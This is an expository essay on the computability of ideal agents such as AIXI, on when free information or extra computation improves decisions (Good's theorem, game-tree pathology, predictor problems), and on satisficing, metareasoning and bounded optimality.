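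Leike and Hutter describe a program that produces converging guesses as an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any moment and use its latest guess, which will be close to the right answer if the program has run for long enough. The difficulty is knowing how long that is. Suppose another program could calculate a bound on the error of each guess, and these bounds shrank to zero. To get an answer accurate to 0.01, one could wait until the bound fell below 0.01. The same would work for any other accuracy, so the quantity would be computable. So if a quantity is limit computable but not computable, no program can calculate such bounds. In discounted planning, the truncation bound is an error bound of this kind.

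Other questions, such as whether a program stops on every input, are not even limit computable. No method of guessing converges to the right answer for every program. However many inputs we have checked, infinitely many are left, and a program that is still running on one of them may only need more time. A program stops on a single input if there is a step at which it stops, but here there must be such a step for every input. Logicians rank questions by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in them. *Undecidable problems* gives an example that is harder than the halting problem, a generalized Collatz problem in which we have to decide whether every starting number reaches 1 under a given rule similar to Collatz's.

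Winning strategies can be harder still. In *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, Blass (1972) studied games in which two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever. If the rules are computable, a winning strategy always exists somewhere in an extended version of this ranking, called the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, but no single level is high enough for all such games. The finite strategies that Büchi and Landweber found for endless games require much simpler rules, which a device with finitely many states can check.

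### What AIXI is

UDT leaves the probabilities and the utility function open, so it is hard to say how difficult its best policy is to compute. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he proposed in 2000, is more specific. It mathematically defines an agent that starts without knowing what world it is in and learns by acting. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It aims to maximize the expected total of its rewards, with later ones discounted.

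Like the agent in de Blanc's proof, AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate and normally gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Every weight is positive. Given a sequence of actions, the weight it assigns to a sequence of observations and rewards is

the sum, over every environment, of its weight × the probability of that sequence in the environment

Suppose only two environments matter, with programs of 3 and 5 bits and weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so the first is initially four times as probable as the second. The agent then observes something with probability 0.1 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.0125 and about 0.028, so the second environment now has a probability of 69%. AIXI uses these probabilities to search as far into the future as its rewards count, taking the maximum over its own actions and the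 average over what might follow.

No program can carry out AIXI's policy. Leike and Hutter prove this by supposing that one can. An environment could then run a copy of the program to predict each of the agent's actions. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as predicted. Once the agent does anything else, every reward is 1.

This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight, w. AIXI eventually learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so it comes to expect almost no reward from continuing to follow it. But it expects at least a fraction w of the maximum reward from deviating, because deviating would earn the maximum in this environment and no environment gives less than 0. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program follows AIXI's policy.

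Although AIXI fills the gap that UDT leaves, the policy it defines as best also depends on weights that somebody has to choose. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI behave very badly. It also shows that, across all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another.

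### Why the original AIXI is hard to approximate

Something that no program can compute may still be limit computable. Leike and Hutter hold, without proving it, that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". AIXI as Hutter first defined it doesn't meet this requirement, for two reasons.

One obstacle is that actions can tie. Suppose a program's estimates for two actions both converge to 0.5, but which estimate is higher keeps switching forever. The values are limit computable, but the program's guess about which action is better never settles.

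An agent can avoid this by accepting a small loss. If it switches only when another action looks better by more than a fixed margin, it will stop switching once the estimates settle, and its final choice will be close to the best. Leike and Hutter note that the agent can shrink the margin towards zero over time and so end up losing almost nothing.

The other reason is that some environments end. A program may generate a few observations and rewards and then nothing more. Hutter's original formula counts the rewards in the first m steps, but only for histories that last m steps, and then lets m grow without limit. The formula therefore ignores any history that ends, as if the agent were certain to survive forever.

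Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible actions. One brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other brings a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no more rewards. The original AIXI chooses the second action, so in such cases it doesn't maximize expected reward, which it was supposed to do.

Conditioning on survival also makes the value harder to compute. With more computing time, a program finds more histories that last m steps, which raises its estimate. But as m increases, fewer histories last that long, which lowers the estimate. Computing the value would require determining which environments continue forever. This is similar to determining whether a program stops on every input, since both depend on whether something happens in infinitely many cases.

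Leike and Hutter replace the formula with a recursive value function, which counts each reward when it arrives, whether or not the environment later ends. The agent in the example then takes the reward of 1. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only add to the total, and the value becomes limit computable. If the agent also accepts actions within a small margin of the best, to deal with ties, its policy is limit computable too.

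The table gives an upper limit on how difficult each version is. A program that could look up whether any other program stops could compute everything that is limit computable. Each level above that requires answers to harder questions, about programs that can look up the answers from the level below.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Epsilon-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
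| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Original AIXI with an endless future | Two levels above | One level above |
| AIXI with the recursive value function | One level above | Limit computable |

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI isn't computable for any of the usual weights, which come from a choice of programming language. They also prove that even an epsilon-optimal version of the original AIXI can fail to be limit computable, but this proof covers only specially constructed weights.

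Nesov's claim about finite approximations therefore depends on how one defines AIXI. With the recursive value function, a program's guesses converge to a nearly optimal policy. But that policy isn't computable in general, so nobody can always tell when a guess is good enough to use.

### Finite versions of AIXI

Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run, AIXItl. It considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each one t steps of computing time per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its value. AIXItl accepts a program only if it can find a proof that the program never overestimates, and then it takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore does at least as well as any program within these limits can be proved to do.

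Apart from the search for proofs, AIXItl takes about t × 2ˡ steps per decision. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to run. At a microsecond each, a decision would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, and every extra bit would double the time. AIXItl removes the infinities, as Nesov said was sometimes possible, but it is too slow for anyone to use.

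In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues described a program that needs much less computation in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. Instead of considering all programs, it uses a family of models that predict what comes next from a limited stretch of recent history, and it replaces the full search with Monte Carlo tree search. Without being given the rules, it learned to play several small games, including noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it could observe only part of the maze.

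More computing time lets this program search more thoroughly, but the program still doesn't become AIXI, because it only considers environments within its family of models. Other methods soon learned harder games. Leike describes DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games from screen images and reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. The network learned to estimate the value of each action, without averaging over all possible environments.

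### Agents that have to predict each other

AIXI considers only environments that a program could generate, but no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour. If two AIXI agents share a world, each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment may not be among those that either agent considers. This is a case of the grain of truth problem in game theory. An agent can count on learning to predict others if it starts by giving positive probability to what they will actually do.

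Leike's solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. One can ask it whether a program will print 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite. Always returning yes would be wrong because the program would then never print 1, and always returning no would be wrong because it would always print 1. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and at that probability a random answer is allowed.

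Leike uses a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies large enough to include agents that reason about the whole class. The class is limit computable, so a program can approach it but can't in general compute how close it has come. His agents use Thompson sampling: they pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. He proves that in any computable environment with several such agents, even one they don't know in advance, their behaviour converges to within a chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may be a poor one. In the coin example, picking $10 on both sides was also an equilibrium, but it paid half as much as the best policy.

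## Can more computation make a decision worse?

Nesov's claim about approximation assumes that an agent decides better as its resources grow. This seems safe, because an agent could always leave extra computing time unused and decide as it would have without it. Similarly, a well-known 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good shows that looking at free information before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility.

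### Why free information should help

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one chance of winning given that a champion will ride it, and a different chance given that and many other facts. If each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, it isn't obvious why a bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had all given similar arguments before Good.

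Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains the theorem with a bet that pays $1 if the horse Red Rum wins and costs $1 if he loses. The bettor thinks Red Rum has a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster then offers a free forecast that is equally likely to be good or bad. The bettor thinks Red Rum has a 70% chance of winning if the forecast is good and a 30% chance if it is bad. After a good forecast, the bet is worth $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40, and after a bad one the bettor can decline it. Listening to the tipster is therefore worth 20 cents on average.

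The general proof compares two sums:

Without looking: the maximum, over every option, of the sum over answers of P(answer) × the option's expected utility given that answer

After looking: the sum over answers of P(answer) × the maximum, over every option, of its expected utility given that answer

An agent that doesn't look must use the same option whatever the answer, while an agent that looks can use the best option for each answer. The second sum is therefore at least as large as the first, and larger unless one option is best for every answer. Similarly, a country that chooses the best tax system for each region will do at least as well in total as one that imposes a single system everywhere. The theorem is only about averages, so the tipster may still be wrong about a particular race.

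Good's proof is also about observation, not calculation. Its agent has coherent probabilities, so it is already certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, and it can't learn anything by calculating. But Good treated consulting one's own records as a kind of observation, and we could treat the result of a calculation the same way, as long as the agent has sensible probabilities for what the result will be.

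### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof needs several assumptions:

- Looking costs nothing, including time.
- The agent maximizes expected utility.
- The agent updates by conditionalization, meaning that its new probability for each hypothesis is its old probability for that hypothesis given what it has learned. It also knows in advance that it will do this.
- The possible answers don't overlap, and they cover every case.
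- Knowing the answer doesn't change how good the options are.
- Nobody reacts to the agent's looking or to its having the information.

Reading a summary of a crime novel spoils the book, which breaks the assumption that knowledge leaves the options as good as before. People also often have preferences that no expected-utility maximizer could have. Most would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Ahmed and Salow show that someone with both preferences can have a reason to avoid free information about the draw that decides these gambles. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, found that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to be represented by a single probability.

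Looking before betting can even guarantee a loss. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position. They can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If the hand points at 52, they learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of these are odd, so the bet on odd looks worth 67 cents, and they buy it and lose. If the hand is at an odd position, they lose a bet on even for the same reason. Without looking, they would have thought each bet was worth 50 cents and bought neither.

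The possible answers overlap here, because position 52 is consistent with what people would learn if the hand were at 51, 52 or 53. One could object that anyone who knew they had learned "51, 52 or 53" would work out that the hand was at 52. Ahmed and Salow reply that a glance doesn't tell people exactly what they have learned from it. This is plausible for a quick glance, though philosophers disagree about it.

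The assumption that nobody reacts matters most for agents that face predictors. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz 2021) describes an agent that must choose a black box or a white box, and can first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that she expected this and takes the black box. Before looking, if the agent regards her prediction as already fixed, it values taking the black box at only 50 cents. So it prefers not to look, even though the weather has nothing to do with what is in the boxes.

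### Games in which deeper search is worse

Chess programs play better when they search deeper, and until about 1980 researchers assumed this was true of games in general. Dana Nau and Don Beal then independently discovered that it is false for some games. Beal built a simple mathematical model of a program that estimates the value of positions a few moves ahead and works back by minimax, Shannon's method. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he was surprised to find that the values the program got by searching were slightly less trustworthy than its direct estimates.

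Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, studied artificial games without draws. Whenever a player's choice matters, m of the available moves keep a win for that player and n don't. A program searches ahead to choose a move, and its estimates of positions contain independent random errors. Nau proved that for almost every pattern of errors, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, searching deeper brings the chance of a correct move closer to m/(m + n), the chance of picking one at random. A deeper search is more likely to give every move the same value, which forces the program to guess. The theorem applies only when the search stops before the end of the game.

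Nau could be suspected of designing these games to produce this result, so *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982) uses a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study how efficiently programs search. Each square of a board contains a 1 or a 0 at random. Two players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, the first cutting vertically and the second horizontally, until one square is left. Whoever moved last wins if that square contains a 1. The obvious way to estimate how good a position is is to count the 1s.

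Nau also tried a version in which similar positions tend to have similar values. He gave every move in the game tree a score of +1 or −1 at random, and put a 1 in a square if the scores of the moves leading to it had a positive total. The table shows how often a program chose correctly 14 moves from the end, when one of its two moves would win and the other would lose.

| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Version with related positions |
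|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that looked 12 moves ahead did no better than a coin toss, and worse than one that counted the 1s after a single move. Looking one move further made it perfect, because it then reached positions in which the count shows exactly who will win.

The deeper searches made worse decisions even though they used better estimates. The count becomes much more reliable as the board shrinks. Three moves from the end, a program that looks only one move ahead already chooses correctly 94.7% of the time. Inaccurate estimates near the end of the game therefore can't explain the worse decisions.

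### How errors grow in a search

A small calculation shows how searching can add errors. Suppose every position offers two moves, and the program misjudges who will win with probability 0.1, independently for each position it estimates. If it looks one move ahead, there are three cases:

- Both moves lose. The program wrongly thinks the player can win if it misjudges either resulting position, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
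- One move wins. The program misses the win if it misjudges the winning move and judges the losing move correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- Both moves win. The program misses this only if it misjudges both, which has a probability of 0.1² = 0.01.

Whether searching helps depends on how often both moves lose, one wins or both win. In a game like Pearl's, where positions are unrelated to each other, the player to move can win about 62% of positions, so these cases make up 38%, 47% and 15% of positions. The average error rises from 10% to 11.7% after looking one move ahead, 14.1% after two and 16.0% after three.

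Now suppose the two moves from a position always have the same result, and half of all positions are wins. The average error after one move is still (0.19 + 0.01)/2 = 10%, but after two moves it falls to 2.8%. To misjudge a position in which every line of play wins, the program has to make several mistakes at once. The example is extreme because a player whose moves all have the same result has nothing to decide, but it shows why related positions help.

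Nau thought that chess and checkers mostly avoid pathology for this reason. A player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most moves, so strong positions usually lead to other strong positions. He suspected that most games have some tendency towards pathology, but that other factors usually outweigh it.

Later work supports this up to a point. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) describes positions by real numbers instead of as wins or losses, and finds that an appropriate model of the errors is enough to remove the pathology. Zuckerman and colleagues (2018) write that deeper search has almost always produced better players in popular games, but note that David Mutchler proved that pathology exists in a search method for games with more than two players. Pathology can also occur without an opponent, and *Thinking Too Much* (2008) examines it in programs that find routes across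 maps from commercial computer games.

None of this contradicts Good's theorem, because a minimax program doesn't update coherently. It treats its estimates as if they were correct. Suppose its errors are independent and it estimates that each of two moves loses with probability 0.9. The probability that both lose is then 0.81, but minimax takes the better of the two estimates, which is 0.9. It doesn't allow for the chance that one estimate is better only because of an error. A program that combined its estimates correctly would not, on average, make worse decisions by looking further ahead.

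### An agent that can compute the prediction

In game-tree pathology, extra computation hurts because the agent handles its own errors badly. Extra computation can also hurt an agent that makes no errors, if somebody is predicting the agent's choices.

Newcomb's problem is like the two-box example from Schwarz's critique of functional decision theory, except that the box that may hold $1 million is opaque. The agent must take either that box or both boxes without knowing whether the opaque one is full. Schwarz also considers a version in which the agent can first look inside the opaque box for free. Whatever it sees, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more. If the predictor knows that the agent will look and then take both, the opaque box will be empty, so looking costs the agent almost $1 million.

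Gary Drescher devised a problem in which the agent learns what is in the box by calculating instead of looking. Vladimir Slepnev posted it on the forum LessWrong in 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". The predictor is a computer program, and the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The outcome follows in four steps:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns what it predicted.
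2. It now treats the prediction as settled. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 instead of $1 million. If it is empty, taking both gives $1,000 instead of nothing. So the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it doesn't need to. It can follow the argument in the first two steps and conclude that the agent will take both boxes.
4. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

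A weaker agent that couldn't compute the prediction might take only the opaque box, because it would see its decision and the prediction as linked. If the predictor could foresee this, the weaker agent would get $1 million. The stronger agent could have ignored its extra computing power and taken only the opaque box too, but the predictor knew that it wouldn't.

UDT doesn't avoid this, because when it judges policies it ignores what the agent has observed but not what the agent has calculated. A UDT1.1 agent chooses its policy before it considers its input, which is why it pays in counterfactual mugging. But the prediction in Drescher's problem is a mathematical fact, not part of the input, and the agent learns it through its mathematical intuition, M. Nesov wanted M to revise its estimates as it gets more computing time. With enough time, such an M becomes certain of the prediction, and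 the agent then concludes that its choice can't affect what is in the box.

AIXI would lose for a similar reason, despite its unlimited computing power. It doesn't recognise that a predictor's program may be reasoning about AIXI itself. It would work out what was in the opaque box and take both boxes, and even a simple predictor could foresee this.

In another problem on Slepnev's list, two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Two equally powerful agents might agree on $5 each. But a human who plays against a superintelligence can write $9. The superintelligence predicts this, and its best response is to write $1. It would do better if it couldn't predict the human, or if the human knew it would refuse to give in.

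### What the agent should do instead

LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists several posts on Drescher's problem, including one on Nesov's "diagonal method" and one on Abram Demski's "policy selection", both of which involve deciding early.

The simplest way to decide early is to take the opaque box without computing the prediction. A person could do this easily, but Slepnev objected that the existing formal versions of UDT couldn't, because they included no concept of when to stop thinking. They searched, up to some limit, for proofs about what would follow from each action, and acted on what they found.

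It is also hard to say when the agent should stop thinking. It has to think long enough to establish that the predictor is reliable, since otherwise it has no reason to leave $1,000 behind, but it has to stop before it can work out the prediction. Contributors to the discussion disagreed about whether such a moment always exists, and the answer seems to depend on how the agent reasons. An agent that accepts only proofs may be unable to establish the predictor's reliability in time, whereas one that assigns probabilities to unproved statements may already be confident enough.

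Nesov's method is meant to keep the agent from discovering certain facts too early, so that it decides while its choice still appears to matter. One objection is that running the predictor's program amounts to a proof of what it predicts. An agent that checks every proof up to a certain length will find that proof if the predictor is quick enough.

With policy selection, the agent uses a short calculation to choose a policy for responding to all its later calculations, much as UDT1.1 chooses a policy for responding to observations. Its policy could be to take only the opaque box, whatever it later works out about the prediction. The agent can still use its computing power for everything else, but it has to choose the policy using rough early estimates. If it overestimates the predictor's accuracy, it may give up $1,000 and find the opaque box empty. So the agent needs to know which of its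 later discoveries to act on and which to ignore, and nobody has found a general rule for this.

### Is the problem fair?

Others think the agent makes no mistake. Nesov argued that the predictor in this problem might as well be a rock, because its answer doesn't depend on what the agent decides. Someone who faces a rock marked "both boxes" should take both, because they can't get the $1 million, even if the rock's owner would have given a different rock to a different person.

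Supporters of the problem reply that the predictor differs from a rock because it reasons about the agent. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes only because it knows the agent will compute the prediction and treat it as settled. If the agent reasoned differently, the prediction would be different too. Nesov's argument shows that the agent can do no better once it has treated the prediction as settled, but the dispute is about whether the agent should treat it that way.

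Another critic considered the problem ill posed, arguing that a predictor should be able to respond only to an agent's strategy (what it would do in each situation), not to the theory that produced it. Otherwise, one could make any decision theory look good by inventing a problem that rewards it. For example, someone could offer a dollar to every agent whose source code, read as a number, is prime, and no theory of choice could help an agent win it.

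The prime-number example shows that some problems are unfair, but the predictor in Drescher's problem rewards a decision, whatever reasoning leads to it. Slepnev pointed out that a simple agent that always takes one box would get $1 million, and one that always takes both would get $1,000. Ruling out such problems would also do little to help an agent that met one, which could happen because people and institutions do try to work out how others think.

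It's also unclear whether the agent has good reason to trust the predictor. According to a comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent in two formal versions of the problem can't prove that the predictor's system of reasoning is consistent, so it may be right to take both boxes. But the comment also calls it worrying that the agent can prove it would get nothing by taking only the opaque box, and can't prove that it would get $1 million.

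### When more computation does help

More computation reliably improves a decision if the agent soundly evaluates the lines of play it hasn't finished examining, and if the environment doesn't respond to how the agent reasons. A sound evaluation has to account for how wrong the agent's estimates could be. For discounted rewards, the truncation bound does this by allowing for the most that the ignored future could be worth.

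Looking an extra step ahead can make a particular decision worse, even though each step lowers the limit on how much the agent could lose. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. Option C gives rewards of 1, 0 and 2 in the first three steps, option D gives 0, 1.5 and 0, and neither gives anything afterwards. An agent that looks one step ahead correctly prefers C, by 1 to 0. If it looks two steps ahead, it switches to D, by 1.35 to 1, which gives it 1.27 less discounted reward overall. If it looks three steps ahead, it returns to C, by 2.62 to 1.35.

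Rivals, negotiators and predictors may respond to an agent's reasoning, unlike the weather or a shuffled pack of cards. Nesov's claim about approximation is therefore least reliable in problems that involve predictors, where UDT also differs most from older theories.

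## What is the best decision for an agent with limited computation?

An agent can think for too long even when nobody is predicting its choices. A chess player who takes an hour to find the best move may lose on time, and a shopper who spends all weekend comparing kettles may save less money than the weekend was worth. Since the 1950s, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of the best decision for an agent whose thinking takes time.

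### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon's answer was satisficing, a word he coined by blending "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer takes the first option that meets a set standard, called the aspiration level.

Suppose someone is selling a car. One offer arrives each day, equally likely to be any amount up to $10,000, and each day costs the seller $200.

| Aspiration level | Average sale price | Average wait | Average left after costs |
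|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5,000 | 1 day | $4,800 |
| $6,000 | $8,000 | 2.5 days | $7,500 |
| $8,000 | $9,000 | 5 days | $8,000 |
| $9,500 | $9,750 | 20 days | $5,750 |

The best level is $8,000. A seller who already has an offer of $8,000 has a 20% chance of a better one the next day, and a better one would be $1,000 higher on average. Waiting a day is therefore worth $200 on average, which is what it costs. A satisficer with the right level does as well as anyone can in this problem.

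To calculate that level, the seller has to know how offers vary, and Simon thought people often lack this kind of information. They can instead start with a guess and adjust it. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer studied 628 used-car dealers and found that 97% set prices in roughly this way. Most started in the middle of the range for similar cars and cut the price by about 3% if a car hadn't sold after 24 days.

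Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's work with describing how real people and firms behave, but point out that it didn't produce a general theory of how a limited agent should decide. Satisficing is a decision procedure, and it doesn't define a best decision unless somebody supplies an aspiration level.

### Counting the cost of thinking

I. J. Good proposed a more general standard in 1971. He called ordinary maximization of expected utility "type I" rationality, and defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II agent stops thinking when further thought would improve its decision too little to justify the time and effort.

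Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later applied this idea to individual steps of a calculation. As Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, their approach treats a computation as an action, which the agent should choose for its expected utility. The value of a computation is

the expected improvement in the agent's choice − the cost of the computation

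The improvement from a computation is the difference in value between the agent's new choice and its old one, both judged using the computation's result. A computation that can't change the choice therefore has no benefit, however much the agent learns from it. Suppose a chess program estimates the value of one move at 0.7 and another at 0.4, and a deeper search is known to change the second estimate by at most 0.2. The program should skip that search because it would play the first move anyway.

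### How many times to simulate a coin

A betting problem shows how quickly the benefit of thinking can shrink. An agent wins a prize if it correctly predicts one toss of a biased coin. The coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Before betting, the agent can run a simulation with the same bias as the coin.

If k simulated tosses include h heads, the probability that the real toss lands heads is (h + 1)/(k + 2). After a single simulated head, this probability is 2/3, so the agent should bet on heads. After three tosses, the number of heads is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the more likely side has a probability of 4/5, 3/5, 3/5 or 4/5 respectively. The agent is therefore right 7/10 of the time. Even an agent that knew the exact bias would be right only 3/4 of the time.

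| Simulated tosses | Chance of being right | Net gain if a toss costs 0.05 of the prize | Net gain if a toss costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.647 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.464 | 0.664 |

The first toss raises the chance of being right by 1/6, and the next two together raise it by only 1/30, or 1/60 each. So if the agent must fix the number of tosses in advance and each toss costs between 1/60 and 1/6 of the prize, one toss is best. Edward Vul and colleagues made a similar argument in 2014 to explain why people often seem to decide from very few mental samples.

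The second toss is useless by itself. If it matches the first, the agent keeps its bet, and if it doesn't, the two sides are equally likely and the agent can still keep its bet. An agent that valued computations one at a time would always stop after the first toss, even if the penalty for each toss were almost zero. This would be a mistake, because the second toss can make a third one useful.

An agent that can stop at any time should make a third toss only if the first two disagree, because otherwise the third can't change the majority. The first two disagree a third of the time, so the agent makes an average of 4/3 tosses after the first, for the same gain of 1/30. This is better than stopping after one toss if each toss costs less than 1/40 of the prize. A type II agent therefore has to compare whole plans for thinking, which is itself a planning problem.

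### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

Working out the table above takes effort. Suppose each toss costs 0.05 and an agent usually makes three, which earns it 0.55 on average. Making one would earn it 0.617. If working out the table costs 0.1 of the prize, the agent should stick to its habit for a single bet, because the table would improve its result by less than 0.07. But it can't know this without estimating how much the table would help, and that also takes effort. It could then ask whether the estimate was worth making, and so on without end.

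Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser analysed this regress in 1988, as did Barton Lipman in 1991. It also arises in programs that choose a machine-learning method for a dataset, which Hüllermeier and colleagues study. Such a program can test a method only by training a model with it, so it has to decide which methods to test and when to stop, and these decisions also use resources. One program, auto-sklearn, starts with methods that worked well on earlier datasets. Another, ML-Plan, decides when to switch from looking for new methods to re-examining the most promising ones.

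A program that simply follows rules like these avoids the regress, but the rules then need some other justification. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools manage their own computation in a provably optimal way.

Russell and Subramanian also note that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. On their reading of Good, a type II chess program runs whichever sequence of computations leads to the best move within the time limit. The ideal sequence might be very short and just happen to end with the right move, but the program can't recognise it without already knowing which move is right.

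### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating whole programs. Their definition of bounded optimality uses four things:

- M, a machine
- L, the finite set of programs that M can run
- E, a set of environments, each with a probability
- U, a utility function that gives a number to each complete history of an environment

The value of a program l, written V(l, M, E), is the average utility of the histories that result when M runs l, with each environment weighted by its probability. A bounded-optimal program is one for which

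V(l, M, E) = the maximum of V over every program in L

Under this definition, some program must be best as long as every program has a defined value, because L is finite. The formula in UDT1.1, by contrast, may have no maximum if there are infinitely many policies. Russell and Subramanian's example is a computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess. Its memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them can't play chess at all, but at least one has the best expected score.

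Bounded optimality ends the agent's regress because a program's value depends only on what it does and when. If a program spends time deciding how long to think, its value already reflects the delay, so no higher-level decision has to account for it.

Suppose three programs each make 1,000 of the coin bets, again with 0.05 of a prize deducted for each simulated toss. One that always simulates three tosses earns 550 prizes on average. One that first works out the table, for a deduction of 0.1, and then simulates a single toss for each bet earns 616.6. One that simulates a single toss for each bet without working out the table earns 616.7, the most of the three. Working out the table wasn't worthwhile for one bet, but over 1,000 bets it gains more than 66 prizes compared with always simulating three tosses.

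### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded-optimal programs for a simulated machine that sorts letters. A neural network reads the postcode and picks a bin. Slower networks are more accurate, but nobody knows exactly when the next letter will arrive. When it does, the machine has to act on its best answer so far or put the current letter in a reject bin.

With a known deadline, the best program would run only the most accurate network that could finish in time. If there were instead a fixed penalty for every second, it would run the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty for its running time. With an uncertain deadline, it can be better to run a quick network first and then a slower one, so that an answer is ready if time runs out before the slower one finishes.

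The simulation used 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network taking t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. Performance peaked at about six letters a minute for both the best sequence of networks and the best single network. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the gaps between letters became more variable. The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so a real sorter might gain more or less.

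### Allowing for a faster machine

A small change in a machine's speed can change which program is best for it, so exact bounded optimality makes it difficult to prove general results. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare sorting methods, and they usually ignore differences that a fixed increase in speed would remove. Russell and Subramanian do the same in asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n above n₀,

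V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V* is a program's worst score in any environment of complexity n. Once the environments are complex enough, the program can match any rival's worst score if it runs on a machine k times as fast. This guarantee is weak if k is enormous.

Under the looser standard, a single program can work for any deadline. It first runs the best program for a limit of one second. It then starts again with the best program for two seconds, then four, then eight, and keeps the best answer so far. If another program would have an answer after t seconds, the first limit of at least t seconds is less than 2t. All the limits up to that one add up to less than 4t, so running the sequence on a machine four times as fast will give an equally good answer by time t.

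Russell and Subramanian's example has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The doubling program does nothing at the 1-second limit, runs the 2-second procedure once at the 2-second limit and again at the 4-second limit, and then runs the 7-second procedure. The whole run takes 11 seconds on the original machine, or 2.75 seconds on one four times as fast.

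Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first ten seconds. On the faster machine, the doubling program scores 0.55 and the best program for that deadline scores 0.58. On the original machine, the doubling program scores only 0.16 and the best program scores 0.25, so the doubling program's flexibility can lower the score considerably when faster hardware isn't available.

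With a deadline, the program can run until a signal stops it. If each unit of time instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the program needs a test for when its answer is good enough, so Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level. This is Simon's rule again, except that the designer calculates the level from the value lost per unit of time.

### The best program still has to be found

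Bounded optimality defines the best program without saying how to find it. It implies that some chess program is the best one for an eight-megabyte computer, but Russell and Subramanian don't know which. Comparing all the possible programs would take even longer than searching all of Shannon's tree. Choosing programs removes the agent's regress, but the designer still faces one, because the designer also has limited time and must decide how much of it to spend on the design.

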